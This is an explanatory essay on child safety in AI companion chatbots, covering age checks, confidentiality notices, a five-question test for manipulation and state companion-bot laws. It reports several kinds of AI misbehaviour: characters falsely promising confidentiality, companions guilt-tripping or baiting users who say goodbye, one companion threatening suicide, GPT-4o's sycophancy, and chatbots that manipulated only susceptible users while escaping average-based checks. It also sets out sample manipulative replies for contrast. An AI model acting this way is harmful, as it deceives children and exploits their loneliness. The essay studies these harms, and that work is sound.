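To check ages under COPPA, a company may have to collect a child's information to discover that it needed permission to collect it. In the 2025 amendments, the FTC declined to let companies collect photographs for age estimation without parental consent. Ten months later it announced that it would not take action against general and mixed-audience services that collect personal information only to determine age. The law firm Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) calls this a first step towards resolving the tension. The companies must meet several conditions, including giving clear notice, using reasonably accurate methods and keeping the data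 only for checking age, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification*. The commission also plans to review the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026).

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification one of several ineffective ideas that lawmakers have carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. But parental controls protect only children whose parents have set them up, and a company that offers a safeguard for children has to identify which users are children or apply it to everyone. Some protections should cover everyone anyway. For example, a company doesn't need to know a user's age to answer truthfully when the user asks who can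 see the conversation.

### What clinicians promise a teenager

A doctor who treats adolescents can't promise complete secrecy either. Most offer conditional confidentiality, which means they promise privacy but explain the exceptions before the patient discloses anything. With a 15-year-old girl, for example, the doctor typically explains this to her and her mother together, then asks the mother to leave the room. What the girl says next stays private unless she or someone else is in serious danger, or someone is abusing her. If an exception applies, the doctor tells the girl before telling anyone else, when that is safe, and asks how she would like her mother to hear about it.

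Carol Ford and colleagues tested the effect of promises of confidentiality in a randomised trial published in 1997. They played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high school students. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, explained the exceptions in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third.

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
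|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Private, with stated exceptions | 62% |
| Completely private | 72% |

Being honest about the exceptions therefore had a drawback, but students still responded better to a limited promise than to hearing nothing about confidentiality. The students were imagining a visit to a doctor, and a real child talking to software may react differently. Unlike the students listening to the recorded doctor, a teen who dislikes a companion's exceptions can also open another app that claims to have none.

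### Chatbots that promised secrecy

Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, asked five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI whether they would share what the user was telling them. All five said the conversation was confidential. One reply was the "just between you and me" promise in the filing by the attorneys general.

The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, quoted a reply worded the same as another of the five. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space to share openly" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. In its filing, the Trustee called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous". It noted that the policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if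 the business were sold, and that the company had updated the policy on 1 July while looking for a buyer. The bankruptcy auction has since ended, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

The testers played an adult, so these replies don't show what children heard. But a child who gave a false age could have opened the same characters.

A label under the chat told users to treat everything the character said as fiction. That is a poor defence of the character's answers about privacy, because the user had asked about the real world. Hengesbach and Winters found that the company's terms allowed it to "distribute" and "commercialize and otherwise use" what people typed. The company may not have intended the contradiction between its terms and the character's answers, since a language model playing a therapist tends to write what therapists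 write, including promises of confidentiality.

The psychiatrist character came closest to good practice. It said it would keep the conversation private unless the user consented or "I believe there's a risk of harm to yourself or others". This is almost word for word how a clinician would explain conditional confidentiality. A clinician who says this has a duty to act on it, but the character's reply did not tell the user whether the company had anyone who would do so.

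A company can prevent this by writing one accurate answer about privacy, instead of letting the model generate one, and having the software display it whenever a user asks any of the characters who can see the chat. Testers can then try to get the characters to contradict it. Accuracy matters even more for children at risk of self-harm, because they learn that confiding was a mistake if an alert is sent after a promise of secrecy.

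### Two opening notices

The drafts below are for an imaginary text companion that infers mood from the child's words but doesn't save the inference. It can alert one adult, whom the family chose during setup. The software would show the first notice and read it aloud.

For a nine-year-old:

> I'm an AI, which is a computer program, not a person. I read what you type and guess how you feel. Sometimes I guess wrong, and you can tell me. The company that made me keeps our chats for 30 days. Your mum can ask to see them. If it looks like you might hurt yourself, the company will tell your mum. I'll try to let you know first. I can miss things. If you are in danger, or someone is hurting you, don't wait for me. Tell a grown-up you trust. Do you want me to remember things for next time, like your pet's name? If you say no, we can still chat.

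For a 15-year-old:

> This is an AI, not a person or a therapist. It reads what you type and guesses your mood to adjust its replies. It doesn't save those guesses, and it remembers facts from earlier chats only if you turn memory on. We keep your chats for 30 days. Our safety staff may read a chat if our software flags it, and a court can order us to hand chats over. We don't show your chats to your parents. If we think you may seriously hurt yourself, we will contact the adult linked to your account. We'll tell them why we are worried, but we won't send them the chat. We'll tell you first unless waiting could put you in danger. We won't contact them just because you say you feel sad. We can miss things. If you need help now, call emergency services or a crisis line. You can ask "Who can see this?" at any time.

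Everything in such a notice has to be true of the product, so a company that trains models on chats, or keeps them for a year, would have to write something less reassuring. The younger child's notice says that her mother can see the chats because COPPA gives parents that right. It names her mother because "a trusted adult" could mean anyone.

Both notices warn that the system can miss things. Without that warning, a child might type a suicidal thought to call for help and then wait for someone to come. The younger child's notice also tells her to go to another adult if someone is hurting her, since the person who receives the alerts could be the one doing it. Neither notice settles how much danger justifies telling an adult against the child's wishes, but the company has to decide that before it can truthfully tell the child when it will do so.

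### Do children take any notice?

Children may tap "OK" without reading any of this, as adults do. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. But those documents would have taken most people about 45 minutes to read, while the notices above take about a minute, so the experiment is better evidence against long policies than against short notices.

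A child can read a notice without understanding it. American police must tell suspects their rights before questioning them in custody. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Thomas Grisso asked juveniles and adults what each of the four warnings meant. About 55% of the juveniles misunderstood at least one, compared with 23% of the adults. Like those warnings, a sentence about when a company will tell a parent describes what may later happen to the child's words under certain conditions.

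Asking people what they have understood seems to improve their understanding. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to explain medical research to participants. Videos and computer presentations often made little difference, but scores improved in all five trials that quizzed participants and corrected their mistakes. The reviewers cautioned that some participants may only have memorised the answers. A companion could ask a nine-year-old, "Who will the company tell if you might get hurt?" and explain again if she says "nobody". Designers should test the wording before release with children of the right age, including those who find reading difficult.

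A child may also understand the notice in September but forget it by March, when something goes wrong. Reminders are the usual remedy. California's companion chatbot law requires one at least every three hours during a continuing conversation with a user the company knows is a minor. It must tell the user to take a break and say that the chatbot isn't human. A girl who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night would never reach three hours. OpenAI has gone further with ChatGPT. According to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), the company has added on-screen cues that identify ChatGPT as an AI and more frequent break reminders for teens who use it for long periods.

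People learn to ignore messages that keep reappearing. Anthony Vance and colleagues showed adults security warnings on their phones over three weeks and found that they heeded the warnings less and less. Warnings that changed in appearance lost their effect more slowly. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have also argued that repeating "I'm not human" may do little for people who already know it, and could distress isolated users by reminding them that nobody is there.

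Reminding a child who may be told is more useful than repeating that the companion is an AI, and the best time to do it is when the conversation turns serious. If a teen writes that she has never told anyone this before, the companion can briefly repeat the exception and invite her to go on. Some teens will stop there, as we would expect from the trial by Ford and colleagues. Those who continue will know who might hear about it.

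Notices will still fail for many children, so a company shouldn't use one to justify anything the child would be upset to discover. Even a clearer notice won't make it acceptable to use what a child confides for advertising, because the child who most needs to talk is probably the least likely to read it.

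## A test for telling support from manipulation

Even after an accurate notice tells a child what a companion is, its next reply can play on her loneliness. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons. This definition is enough to identify the worst replies as wrong, but it is less useful for ordinary ones, because comfort also works on feelings, and a kind reply and a manipulative one can contain the same advice.

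### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless". Facebook denied offering tools that target people by emotional state. A companion that infers a child's mood has similar information and can use it during a conversation.

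The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that not everything people call manipulation is hidden. The target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Likewise, a companion that says "Don't go, I'll be lonely" is openly pressuring the child to stay.

The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) handles guilt trips better. On Noggle's account, there are ideals for our states of mind. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. A boy who is made to feel guilty about going to bed has an emotion that doesn't fit, because he has wronged nobody. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) classes this account as influencer-centred, because whether an act is manipulative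 depends on what the speaker intends.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, but this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers subliminal messages but almost nothing a chatbot writes, because the child reads the words and thinks about them. If it means any influence that isn't a rational argument, it also covers dressing smartly for an interview and speaking softly at bedtime.

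Michael Klenk explains manipulation in terms of carelessness. In his view, a manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reason to act, think or feel that way. A designer who picks a sentence because it keeps children online, without asking whether it gives them a good reason to stay, would be manipulating them.

### When the speaker is software and the listener is a child

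Suppose a company tests two replies to "goodnight", and its software keeps whichever one leads to longer sessions. After many rounds, the winner is a sad message about being left alone. Nobody at the company wrote or wanted a guilt trip. On Noggle's 1996 account, it is hard to identify anyone who tried to manipulate the child, so some philosophers would call the result manipulation only in a looser sense.

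The hidden-influence account partly fits this case, since the child can't see how the company selected the sentence. An account based on bypassed reason depends on what happens in the child's mind, so it can apply to a speaker without intentions. But Klenk's account seems to fit best, because the company chose to reward long sessions and didn't check how the software achieved them. Its drawback is that a careful company might still release a reply that frightens a child into staying, and on Klenk's account this would be an honest mistake, even though the child is still frightened.

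These accounts also need adjusting for children, whose judgement is still forming. Most influence on a six-year-old is hidden from her, as when her father blends vegetables into the pasta sauce, so with young children it matters more whether influence exploits them than whether it is hidden. Noggle's ideals also raise the question of who decides which emotions fit a situation. Parents often decide this, as when they encourage a boy to feel sorry for hitting his sister, but it is not obvious that a toy company should.

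*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) reviews research suggesting that teens reason well in neutral settings but take more risks when social feedback, strong emotion or immediate reward is involved. A message that gives a calm 16-year-old a reason to act at noon could therefore pressure the same teen when they are upset at one in the morning. A company that takes Klenk's view seriously would have to consider both situations.

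### Five questions

There is no generally accepted definition of manipulation, and some philosophers doubt there ever will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical alternative, suggested by Anne Barnhill, which is to identify the feature of an influence that makes people suspicious and then ask whether that feature is a problem. The working test below applies this approach to a companion's replies.

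1. **Whose interest does the reply serve?** It may serve both the child and the company. A useful check is whether the company would keep the reply if it made children use the product less.
2. **Could the company explain it to the child?** The explanation has to include why the company chose those words. "We said that so you would feel bad and stay" would spoil the effect.
3. **Does leaving stay easy?** A child should be able to stop without apologising, arguing or losing anything.
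4. **Does the reply claim feelings the system can't vouch for?** "That sounds hard" describes the child's day. "I cried when I read that" describes an event that did not happen.
5. **Does it point toward other people?** This applies to the conversation as a whole. A companion that ended every reply with "have you told an adult?" would be unbearable.

The first question comes mainly from the worry about carelessness, and the second from the worry about hidden influence. The third is about pressure, and the fourth is about false beliefs and the emotions based on them. The fifth is meant to protect children from dependence that can't be seen in any single sentence.

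Some of these questions matter more than others, so the answers shouldn't be added up into a score. A reply that makes leaving hard or invents a feeling needs rewriting even if it passes everything else, but a reply that doesn't mention other people may be fine. An auditor can't answer the first question from the transcript alone. They would also need to know what the company measured when it chose between versions, because it may have chosen even a harmless-looking sentence for making sessions longer.

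### Four pairs of replies

Each pair below answers the same child in the same situation.

| Situation | Supportive reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nine-year-old says goodnight | "Goodnight! Good luck with the spelling test tomorrow." | "Already? I'll be all alone in the dark until you come back. Just one more story?" |
| A 13-year-old says she has nobody to sit with at lunch | "That sounds like a hard day. Is there anyone you'd like to sit with, even someone you only know a little?" | "That sounds like a hard day. You'll always have me, and I get you in a way those girls never will." |
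| A 14-year-old says his friend shared his secret and is fake | "It makes sense to be angry about that. Do you know how it got out? You could ask him before you decide what to do." | "He was never a real friend. You can tell me anything, because I'd never do that to you." |
| A ten-year-old asks, "Do you love me?" | "I'm a computer program, so not in the way a person can. What made you think of it?" | "Of course I do, more than anyone. Promise you'll never stop talking to me." |

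In the manipulative goodnight, the companion makes it harder for the child to leave and claims to have a feeling. Researchers have found that popular companion apps respond to goodbyes in much the same way. The supportive goodnight doesn't need to mention other people, because the child is going to bed.

Both replies to the lonely girl start with the same sentence, so sympathy doesn't distinguish them. "You'll always have me" is a promise that no company can keep. Character.AI, for example, closed open-ended chat to its younger users. The question in the supportive reply may sound dismissive if she has already tried everyone in the canteen. In that case, the companion would do better to listen for a while before suggesting anything.

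In the third pair, the manipulative reply judges a whole friendship by one bad afternoon and offers the companion as a replacement. It also promises secrecy, even though the company stores the conversation. A supportive reply points the child toward other people, but not always toward this friend. If the friend has been bullying him for months, the companion should not encourage him to make up with the friend, and he may need an adult's help instead.

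"Do you love me?" is the hardest of the four to answer well. A plain "no" would be honest, but it could hurt a child who asked because his parents had been shouting. The supportive reply says what the system is and gives him a chance to explain why he asked. It also avoids confident claims about what a machine might feel, which philosophers still dispute.

Neugnot-Cerioli describes a similar exercise at a two-day workshop of company staff, child-safety groups and academics. The participants wrote two replies to a teen whose best friend gets jealous. Both gave the same advice and suggested the same words to say to the friend. The plainer one mentioned a trusted adult if the teen felt stuck. The other claimed to have gone through jealousy "at your age" and ended by asking the teen to report back so they could plan the next message together. Participants consistently judged replies like the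 second to be riskier, even though the advice was sound. They judged only the written replies, so the exercise doesn't establish how teens would respond.

### Pressing a child to get help

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion that he is thinking about suicide and refuses to tell anyone else. The companion could reply, "If you cared about me, you'd tell your mum tonight. I can't bear this." The reply fails the test, even though it might get him to tell his mother, because the companion invents suffering to make him feel guilty.

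The case for sending it starts with the risk to the boy's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who manipulates a friend to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. It seems plausible that he does the right thing overall, even though an honest method would have been better. The boy's case is arguably stronger because he is a child, and adults may overrule children for their own safety. A suicidal crisis can pass within hours, and if he survives it, he will have years to make his own choices. A human friend in the same position might cry and plead, and few people would blame the friend.

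However, the companion would only be imitating the friend's real tears, and the boy may find that out when he needs to trust the next person who offers help. Guilt is also dangerous here. In the psychologist Thomas Joiner's influential theory of suicide, feeling like a burden on others is one of the main causes, and this reply tells the boy that he is a burden. He may also simply close the app. Finally, a company that trains a model to use guilt for good ends can't be sure that the model will use it only for those ends.

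Philosophers who defend manipulation in emergencies usually do so on the condition that nothing less objectionable would work. This condition is hard for a company to meet because the company can prepare honest replies in advance and test them with clinicians. If the boy still refuses to contact an adult, the company may be able to do so openly, under an exception he already knows about, so it wouldn't need to trick him into doing it himself.

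Honest replies can still be emotional. "Your mum would want to know, even if you woke her up" appeals to the boy's feelings about his mother, and in most families it is true. The companion could say it firmly and more than once, but should not say it to a boy who has said he is afraid of her. The invented suffering would be easier to defend if evidence showed that it saved children whom honest urging did not, but a company can't assume that.

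### Whether simulated warmth is a lie

Some critics would fail the supportive replies as well. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. On this view, "That sounds like a hard day" comforts the girl because it feels as if somebody has noticed her day, when nobody has. Telling her that the companion is an AI doesn't fully solve this problem. Many teens think both, in Neugnot-Cerioli's words, "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone". In a British survey cited in the same work, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

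Defenders reply that children have always talked to things that can't care about them, and that a child who hugs a plush rabbit after a nightmare isn't being deceived. Influencing another person through their feelings isn't always suspect either. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier as manipulation, but he sees nothing bad in it. Warmth may also be useful, because a child who gets a cold answer to a first disclosure may not make another.

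A 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak offers some support to both sides. Adults felt more heard when they received a message written by AI than one written by a person, but they felt less heard once they knew that it came from AI. Part of the message's benefit therefore depended on their not knowing its source.

The philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot that acts as if it had a feeling is often not deceiving anyone in a way that matters. He considers it worse for a robot to hide a capacity it does have, for example by looking away while it continues to record. By that standard, a companion's sympathetic manner may be its most serious deception if it distracts a child from the fact that the company keeps a record of what she says.

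The plush rabbit is still a poor comparison in one respect, because it doesn't answer. Neugnot-Cerioli summarises a four-week experiment with adults in which more relational replies increased signs of attachment, and users came to see the system as more conscious and more like a companion. Careful wording may therefore leave a false impression even if every sentence is defensible. A company could check for this by asking children who have used its product for a month whether the product misses them when they are away. If many say yes, the company should make the replies plainer, even if they do well on the fourth question.

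### The March 2026 guardrails

Neugnot-Cerioli brought together consultations with experts and companies, the workshop, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum that included OpenAI and Google. Workshop participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18. AI systems should not:

- be sexual or romantic;
- encourage over-reliance or exclusivity;
- blur the fact that they aren't human;
- agree with everything by default;
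- respond incautiously when they know little about the situation;
- handle self-harm and other high-risk subjects weakly;
- use tricks that discourage leaving.

The guardrails overlap heavily with the working test, particularly on leaving, exclusivity and false claims to be human, but they also cover some things that the five questions can miss. A companion that tells the 14-year-old "You're right, he's fake" claims no feeling and doesn't stop him from leaving, but it rewards him for a judgement he hasn't examined. The limit on agreeing by default applies directly to this reply. The guardrail about missing context is also valuable, since a companion hears only one side of a quarrel.

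The working test adds questions about the company's motive and its ability to explain the reply. Neugnot-Cerioli discusses commercial incentives at length, but the seven limits describe behaviour, which is easier for an outsider to check. Participants disagreed on how much empathy a system should express, and on when warmth helps a teen seek help or increases dependence. The guardrails are based on expert judgement rather than proof of long-term effects. They were developed for teens, so they may need changing for a six-year-old with a talking toy.

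### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other is exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation with the aim or effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape this ban just by showing that nobody intended the result.

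Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission gives the example in its guidelines of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. None of the four manipulative replies would clearly meet that threshold if a companion sent it once. Months of such replies might if they cut a child off from everyone else, but it would be hard to prove what caused the isolation.

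American states have begun to list the tactics they forbid. By September 2026, 12 states had companion chatbot laws, and nine of those states had laws due to take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). California's 2025 law lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The Washington and Oregon laws both start on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California added time limits for minors in September 2026 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

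The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or direct their product at minors. It lists eight techniques, including pretending to be lonely when a child wants to leave, encouraging a child to keep things from parents, and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers pretending to depend emotionally on the user, offering rewards meant to prolong use, and trying to make a minor who wants to leave feel guilty or sympathetic. It also lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

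New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on the same day and goes further by prohibiting 12 "unsafe" features for minors. The next table applies the three laws to the manipulative replies on a plain reading of their texts, which courts may interpret differently.

| Manipulative reply to | Washington | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight" | Banned | Banned | Banned: suggests human emotion |
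| The lonely girl | Banned if designed to create exclusive reliance | Unclear | Banned: implies a personal relationship |
| The boy with a disloyal friend | Banned if designed to isolate him | Unclear | Banned: gives a personal opinion |
| "Do you love me?" | Probably banned | Banned: simulates dependence | Banned: suggests human emotion |

The word "designed" again raises the problem that the speaker has no intentions. A company could argue that its model produced the sentence and that nobody designed it to isolate anyone. Washington avoids this problem for goodbyes because that part of its list describes what the chatbot does without mentioning a purpose.

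New York's list has the opposite weakness, because it may prohibit some of the supportive replies. It forbids unsolicited questions about a child's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so "What made you think of it?" might violate it. It also forbids using personal matters that the child disclosed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Wishing the nine-year-old luck would be unlawful if he had mentioned the spelling test yesterday. There is a good argument for this rule, since remembering personal details does much to make a companion seem like a friend. But the rule states no exception for safety, so read literally, it would stop a companion from considering a child's mention of suicide the night before.

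ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying New York's law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version would cover homework tutors and prohibit standard, beneficial behaviour. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. His organisation had worked with the sponsor on the bill, according to the New York State Senate.

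These laws also apply when the 15-year-old who won't tell anyone about his suicidal thoughts says he is leaving the chat. Washington and Oregon require companies to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating distress to keep him there, and neither law makes an exception for a child in danger. The companion can still urge him to call someone. In Oregon it must refer him to a crisis line, and if he keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the company must have a further response based on clinical best practice.

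## Why companions hold on to children, and how to prevent it

To stop a companion from pleading with a child who says goodnight, a company has to look at how it earns money and tunes its model, as well as at the companion's wording.

### How a clinging reply can arise

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps, of which three carried advertising and five sold premium extras. Advertising earns more the longer people stay. A subscription earns the same whether a teen chats for ten minutes or three hours, and long chats add to the company's computing costs. But a teen who stops opening the app will soon stop paying, so a subscription business also needs its users to come back.

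The company then tunes its model by having it write several possible replies, which a scoring system rates, and training it to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. This training favours replies that people like at that moment if the scores come from users' ratings, and replies that people answer if the scores come from session length or return visits.

Chai Research, which runs one of the six apps, published an account of the second approach in 2023. The company used people's behaviour in the app to train a model that predicted which replies would keep them engaged, and the chatbot discarded candidate replies with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation grew by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%.

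Warm, agreeable and open-ended replies tend to do well on such measures. If a girl says that lunch was awful, replying "That sounds lonely" may end the exchange, but adding "what did they say?" will probably get an answer. The question is harmless and often kind, but a model that earns a higher score for every answer it gets will learn to ask a question every time, even when the girl is trying to go to bed. A plain goodbye does badly on any measure of session length because it ends the session.

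In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. A company that checks only its chatbot's average behaviour could miss similar manipulation of a few lonely children.

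Companions can also learn to cling from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. Users write possessive characters for one another, and a company could instruct its companion to delay goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish which of these causes produced the replies they recorded. Chai has published work on engagement, but it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five apps that produced any.

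### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented how tuning on ratings went wrong in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the product's main model at the time, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Engineers call this excessive agreeableness sycophancy.

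The update had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A 14-year-old who is furious with a friend will probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes his side. If he follows the advice and loses the friend, he is unlikely to come back a week later and change his rating. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

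Testing before the release did not prevent the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users liked the model. The company's written rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

This is good evidence that ratings can help make a model too agreeable. OpenAI did not report that people stayed longer or found it harder to leave, so this is not evidence of clinging.

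### What companions say when someone leaves

De Freitas and colleagues audited how companions respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each of the six apps and judged all 1,200 answers.

By the researchers' criteria, 37% of the answers from five of the apps were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative answers, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

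The researchers sorted the manipulative answers into six tactics. They then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then said goodbye. The companion replied at random with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows results from the audit and this experiment.

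| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the person is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the person will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
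| Acts as if the person can't leave | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic. The replies counted range from "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say, to a description of the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

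Because people were randomly assigned their replies, the differences in the last two columns are effects of the wording. The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", produced the study's headline result of up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. That figure refers to messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The extra time was about 80 seconds. One such delay would do a child little harm, but a companion that uses the trick every night keeps overriding the child's decision to stop.

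### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Curiosity best explains why the hint worked. People who received it reported more curiosity, and those who wrote back typically asked what the companion wanted to say. The more forceful replies made people angry, and angry people sent more messages without staying much longer, apparently because they were telling the companion off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. This evidence is weaker than the timings because people reported their feelings afterwards, and the researchers could not assign those feelings at random.

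Politeness also kept people talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the software. A child who has been taught not to walk off while someone is talking may find it especially hard to leave.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People who received it did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who received a neutral farewell. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange and said how they would react. They were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it when the companion claimed to be hurt or tried to restrain the user, but not when it used the hint. A company that relies on complaints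 to find bad replies would therefore probably remove the first two kinds and keep the hint, which works best.

No children took part in these studies. The audit used a simulated user, and in the experiments, adults talked to an unfamiliar chatbot. Children may be more curious than adults or worse at ignoring a question, and a child who has talked to a companion for months may feel guilt that adults did not feel after 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues write that researchers still need to study adolescents.

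Flourish shows that a companion can hold a friendly conversation and then let the person leave. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose alongside profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The business model may explain this behavior, but the app may also differ from the others in its underlying model, instructions and characters, and we can't separate these causes by looking at one app.

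### From a longer chat to dependence

Emotional dependence is much more serious than staying for another minute, and the evidence on it is weaker. Two studies from September 2026 describe in detail what dependence can look like.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The companions ended nearly every turn with a question, asked for reassurance and sent messages when the person was away. One woman's companion picked quarrels and then blocked her. Making up with it used up her daily free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

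Another woman said that her companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. A user had based that companion on a character with a mental illness from a novel, so the threat may have come from the character's description rather than from tuning for engagement. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, but they studied chats and recollections, which can't show what a company intended. The study had no minors and no comparison group. Some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and most chose which excerpts to share.

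*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some posters said the chatbot gave them comfort, a place to try out new pronouns, or practice for telling a crush how they felt. Others described giving up sleep and schoolwork, or choosing the chatbot over revising for exams. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

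Nobody verified the posters' ages, and the researchers searched for words associated with attachment, overuse and distress. The posts therefore can't show how common dependence is among teens, or that a companion caused it.

Earlier work on adults found a similar sense of obligation. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about Replika and identified emotional dependence (cited in Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Some users felt that the companion had its own needs and that they had to attend to them.

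In a 2025 trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result is a correlation even though the trial was randomised. Chen and Hiniker cite another randomised trial in which a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. That is better evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a 13-year-old.

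### Rewarding something other than time

Companies can stop rewarding models for holding attention. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to decide which time benefits a child. The GPT-4o update also suggests that rewarding models for ratings instead of time can replace one fault with another.

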